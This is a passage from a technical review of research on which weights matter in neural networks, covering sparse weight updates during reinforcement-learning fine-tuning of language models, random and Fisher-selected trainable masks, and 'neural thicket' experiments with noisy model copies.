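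Repeating Grosse and Backes's experiment with whole filters could directly measure how much of the variation the starting weights account for. Researchers could train a network from ten sets of starting weights, with ten data orders for each, and record the eight filters in a 64-filter layer whose removal raises the loss most. Two random sets of eight share one filter on average, or 12.5%. If runs from the same starting weights shared four, the overlap would be 50%, and the starting weights would account for (0.5 − 0.125) / 0.875, or 43% of the variation.

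The ranking is noisy, so the filters of a single trained network should also be ranked twice, using different test images. If those two lists share only six of eight filters, six is the most we could expect two runs to share, even if the starting weights fully determined which filters matter.

If two runs from the same starting weights rely on different filters, matching filters across the runs by their responses would show whether data order changed what the network learned or only which filters learned it. Splitting the runs after 1%, 5% and 20% of shared training would show when the important filters become fixed, and so how early any score could predict them.

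## Which subnetwork matters when training starts from a pretrained model?

Developers usually adapt a language model to a new task by training it further, starting from weights that already contain much of what the task needs. The symmetry argument still applies, so swapping two neurons before this training would swap their final roles. But the neurons no longer have equal chances of mattering, because they already do different things.

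If we train GPT-2 further on medical papers, for example, we have no reason to expect the neurons that respond to medical text and those that respond to commas to be equally likely to matter most. They were equally likely before pretraining, when their weights were drawn at random. But that draw has already happened, so only the randomness of the new training can still vary.

The word "subnetwork" also changes meaning here. In most work on pretrained models, it refers to the weights that a mask allows training to change. The other weights keep their pretrained values instead of being set to zero, so the whole network still runs.

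### How many weights reinforcement learning changes

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several answers to each problem, a program checks them, and training makes the better ones more likely. A common method, GRPO, scores each answer by how many standard deviations its reward lies above the group's average. If 2 of 8 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then scores 1.73 and each wrong one scores −0.58.

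*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after several kinds of reinforcement learning. The training left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged to within 0.00001, whereas supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers, left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The difference seems to come mainly from how closely the training text resembles what the model already writes. When a model learned to imitate its own correct answers, about 90% of its weights stayed the same.

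They then returned to the model as it was before reinforcement learning and trained only the weights that it had changed. With a method called PRIME, this model scored 72.2% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, compared with 69.8% when all the weights were trained. After training, 90.5% of its weights were within 0.00001 of the fully trained model's and all were within 0.0001, although the second figure would mean little if most weights had moved by less than 0.0001 during training. As with a winning ticket, the choice of which weights to train came from a finished training run.

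Runs from the same pretrained model change many of the same weights. In two runs with different seeds, each changed 36.7% of the weights, and 60.5% of the weights changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 36.7% expected by chance. The pretrained model accounts for about 38% of the variation in which weights changed, by the formula used earlier for repeated runs, (o − q) / (1 − q).

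In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared five models that developers had trained from the same pretrained model with different data and algorithms. In the layer they examined most closely, 55% to 60% of the weights changed by either run in a pair were changed by both, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. The same formula gives about a third for masks of equal size. The runs agreed much more than the pruning masks from one random start that Grosse and Backes compared, though a mask of changed weights is not a pruning mask.

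### What rounding hides

Many of the "unchanged" weights did receive updates, but rounding hid them. These models typically store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with two to three significant digits. Near 0.05, neighbouring values are 0.00024 apart, so an update of 0.0001 disappears when the weight is stored. Near 0.001, they are 0.0000076 apart, so the same update changes the stored value.

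When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity vanished. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) describes a standard set-up in which the optimiser keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, where small updates add up, but the 16-bit copy that runs the model changes only once enough of them have accumulated. If training uses 32-bit numbers throughout, the sparsity disappears.

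Rounding could also make runs look more alike than they are. A small update is more likely to survive rounding when the weight itself is small, and every run starts with the same small weights. Zhu and colleagues found more small weights among the changed ones than expected by chance. They argue that rounding only amplifies a real tendency for training to change certain weights, because the changes also fell in the same rows and columns of the weight matrices in every run.

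To test whether the pretrained weights cause this pattern, they changed the weights in two layers of a Qwen3 model without changing the function each layer computed. In one layer, they rotated the directions that the weights represent. In the other, they also reordered the attention heads, which are groups of weights that work in parallel. After training, the overlap with an unmodified run fell to chance in both layers but stayed high in the rest of the model.

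The rotated layer is good evidence that the pattern depends on how the weights represent the function. Reordering the heads is weaker evidence, because it would lower the overlap by position even if exactly the same heads had changed. By the symmetry argument, the changes move with the heads.

### Training a random one per cent

Training may favour certain weights without needing them. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) tested this by choosing the trainable weights at random. They used three small language models (Qwen2.5-0.5B, its instruction-tuned version and Qwen2.5-1.5B). The tasks were school word problems (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH) and sorting names alphabetically. They trained 1% of the weights in each weight array for 100 to 150 steps and froze the rest at their pretrained values.

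They repeated this with 20 random masks, and nearly all matched or beat full training. They report the accuracies as curves, so small shortfalls are hard to judge. Any two masks shared about 0.5% of their weights, which is exactly what chance predicts for random masks of this size. The low overlap is therefore expected, and the discovery is that masks with so little in common all worked.

With smaller masks, of which they tried five at each size, the results held up until very few weights were left:

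| Share trained | Weights trained in the 1.5B model | Learning rate | Accuracy compared with full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.5 billion | 0.000001 | – |
| 1% | 15 million | 0.0001 | Equal or better for nearly all masks |
| 0.1% | 1.5 million | 0.001 | About equal |
| 0.05% | 770,000 | 0.001 | About equal |
| 0.01% | 150,000 | 0.004 | Much worse |

The learning rates help explain why the choice of weights matters so little. Suppose an output depends on the sum of 1,000 weights and has to rise by 0.1. Full training can raise every weight by 0.0001. If we can change only ten weights, each has to rise by 0.01, 100 times as much, but any ten will work. Adewuyi and colleagues likewise needed a learning rate 100 times as high when they trained 1% of the weights.

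Their theory generalises this example. They assume that only a few combinations of weights noticeably affect the model's answers during this kind of training, and that each combination is spread over many weights. A random subset of weights can then reproduce almost any useful update, as long as the subset has more weights than there are combinations that matter. They estimated that about 44 combinations matter, based on 150 gradients recorded during one run.

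That estimate could not have exceeded 150, because 150 gradients span at most 150 directions. Ignoring constants, the theory also predicts that a few hundred trainable weights might be enough, but the experimental results got much worse at around 50,000 to 150,000. The explanation may be broadly right, but it does not account for the number of trainable weights at which the method fails.

### Choosing better than at random

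Random masks work, but the choice of weights still makes a difference. In the same experiments, spreading the trainable weights at random over the network worked better than training only the first or last layer. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, found a larger difference by choosing the weights to which the model's own answers are most sensitive. For weight i, they measure

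Fᵢ = average of (∂ log p(y|x) / ∂wᵢ)²,

where x is a prompt and y an answer that the model itself wrote with probability p(y|x). They prove that the average gradient of a weight can't exceed s · √Fᵢ, where s is the typical size of the training signal. In reinforcement learning, s is the typical spread of rewards among answers to the same prompt. If half the answers earn 1 and half earn 0, s is 0.5, so a weight with Fᵢ = 0.0001 has an average gradient of at most 0.005.

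They tested the measure on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Before training, the 1% of weights with the highest Fᵢ included 47.4% of the 1% with the largest gradients, compared with 1% for a random choice. Training only the top 0.1% of weights by Fᵢ gave 85% of the improvement on MATH-500 from full training, and training the top 5% gave 99%. Training randomly chosen weights did substantially worse at every subset size.

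This seems to conflict with the success of random masks, but the learning rate may account for much of the difference. Most weights in a random 1% barely affect the output, so they have to change more. Tuning the learning rate separately for random and selected masks on the same model would show how much of the advantage remains.

Before training starts, the measure also predicts which weights will receive large gradients, without needing rewards or correct answers. Methods such as SNIP did poorly at choosing individual weights in untrained networks. Pretraining seems to make such predictions much easier, at least for single weights.

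### Useful variants close to the pretrained weights

In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) used no gradients. They added small random noise to every weight of a pretrained model and estimated the probability that the noisy copy would beat the original's score on a task by at least a chosen margin. This probability rose with model size across Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. The copies that improved most on one task often did worse on others.

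They call such a neighbourhood a thicket of experts. To use it, they make up to 5,000 noisy copies of the model, keep the 50 that score best on a small set of examples, and answer each new question by a vote among those 50. This raised Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K from 79.8% to 87.1%. Some of the gains were superficial. In a similar run, 19.0 percentage points came from fixing the format of answers that were already right, and 12.3 from solving problems the model had previously got wrong.

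The method fails without pretraining. Starting from random weights, it left accuracy near zero at every model size, and it did not improve even a pretrained GPT-2 with 0.1 billion weights. A smaller experiment suggests that the benefit also depends on what the network was pretrained on. Gan and Isola trained a simple network to continue curves and then added noise to its weights. With no pretraining, the noise hardly changed the predictions. After pretraining on many kinds of curve, the noise produced many plausible continuations, some of them better than the original. After pretraining only on straight lines, the network already continued a line almost perfectly, so noise could not help.

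Gan and Isola consider their findings compatible with the lottery ticket hypothesis. In their view, good starting weights are rare when training begins from scratch, but pretraining moves the weights to a region where good solutions are common.

### The same gains without changing any weights

In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced the gains but questioned the explanation. They first added noise to only one of the model's blocks, which was enough to produce much of the improvement. Then they left all the weights alone and changed only the output.

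A language model scores every token in its vocabulary and, in the simplest set-up, writes the token with the highest score. Dufour and colleagues drew one random number per token and added it to that token's score at every step. If "so" scores 1.9 and "then" scores 2.0, a bias of +0.2 on "so" makes the model write "so" instead of "then", and the rest of the answer may change too. Each set of random biases defines one variant of the model. As before, they kept the best 50 variants and combined their answers by vote.

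The table shows accuracy for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. In Countdown, the model has to reach a target number by arithmetic, and MBPP consists of short programming problems. For the ordinary sampling column, the unmodified model answered each problem 50 times with its usual randomness, and its most common answer was scored.

| Task | Original model | Noise on all weights (5,000 variants) | Random output biases (1,000 variants) | Vote over ordinary samples |
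|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6% | 91.7% | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| GSM8K | 87.5% | 89.8% | 91.9% | 89.4% |
| MATH-500 | 63.3% | 80.7% | 81.3% | 77.7% |
| OlympiadBench | 38.0% | 48.3% | 52.5% | 49.8% |
| MBPP | 64.3% | 76.1% | 73.2% | 74.4% |

With equal numbers of variants, weight noise and output biases gave statistically indistinguishable results on 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. Biases were significantly better on three and significantly worse on three. Since the biases don't change the weights, these gains do not require experts among nearby weights. For strong models, voting over varied answers explains most of the improvement. Selecting good variants helps more when the model is weak and its random answers are unreliable.

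Dufour and colleagues do not rule out useful structure near pretrained weights. Their language experiments stop at 7 billion weights, and although they matched the gains of the vote, this does not refute the finding that single noisy copies often beat the original. It is also unclear how easily a search can find the best copies. Lžičař's *Auditing Neural Thickets with Low-Rank Routes* compared the usual selection with searches restricted to a few directions on Countdown, and each did better in two of four comparisons.

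### Changed weights and weights that carry the function

Unlike a pruning mask, a random mask on a pretrained model holds no information about the task, because it is generated from a seed without any data. If 20 such masks all work, the choice of mask explains almost nothing about the result. The model's abilities must come from the pretrained weights and from the values that training gives to whichever weights it is allowed to change.

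The weights that training changes can also differ from those the model depends on most. Suppose two filters contribute 3.0 and 2.0 to an output, and further training raises the second contribution to 2.1. Only the second filter has changed, but the first still supplies most of the output. Mukherjee and colleagues found a real example in the normalisation layers, whose weights hardly changed. These weights scale the signals that enter other layers, so setting them to zero would block those signals and ruin the model.

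Researchers could separate the two roles by taking the trained network and either resetting a set of weights to their pretrained values or setting the same weights to zero. Resetting them would measure how much of the improvement from training depends on their changes, and zeroing them would measure how much of the network's whole function depends on them. If only a random 1% of the weights were trained, resetting them would have to undo all the improvement, because nothing else changed. But that would not show that those weights mattered more than others before training.

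Repeating these experiments with whole neurons would also help. A random 1% of single weights touches almost every neuron in a large layer, so its success does not show that a random 1% of neurons would be enough. The results also may not extend to larger models or harder tasks, since Adewuyi and colleagues tested models with at most 1.5 billion weights.

### Back to the first random draw

None of these studies traces a pretrained feature back to the random weights that pretraining started from. The neuron for medical text may have learned that feature because its starting weights were slightly better suited to it, or because of the order of the training data. Large image classifiers are sensitive to data order, which suggests that the initial weights alone don't determine which neuron learns a feature.

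Splitting runs after some shared training would also work as a test on small language models, if researchers compared the runs neuron by neuron without reordering the neurons. If neuron 12 usually held the same feature even when the runs shared only their random starting weights, the initialisation would still determine which neuron holds which feature. If features matched in this way only after a long period of shared training, early pretraining would determine that assignment, and further training would keep it.
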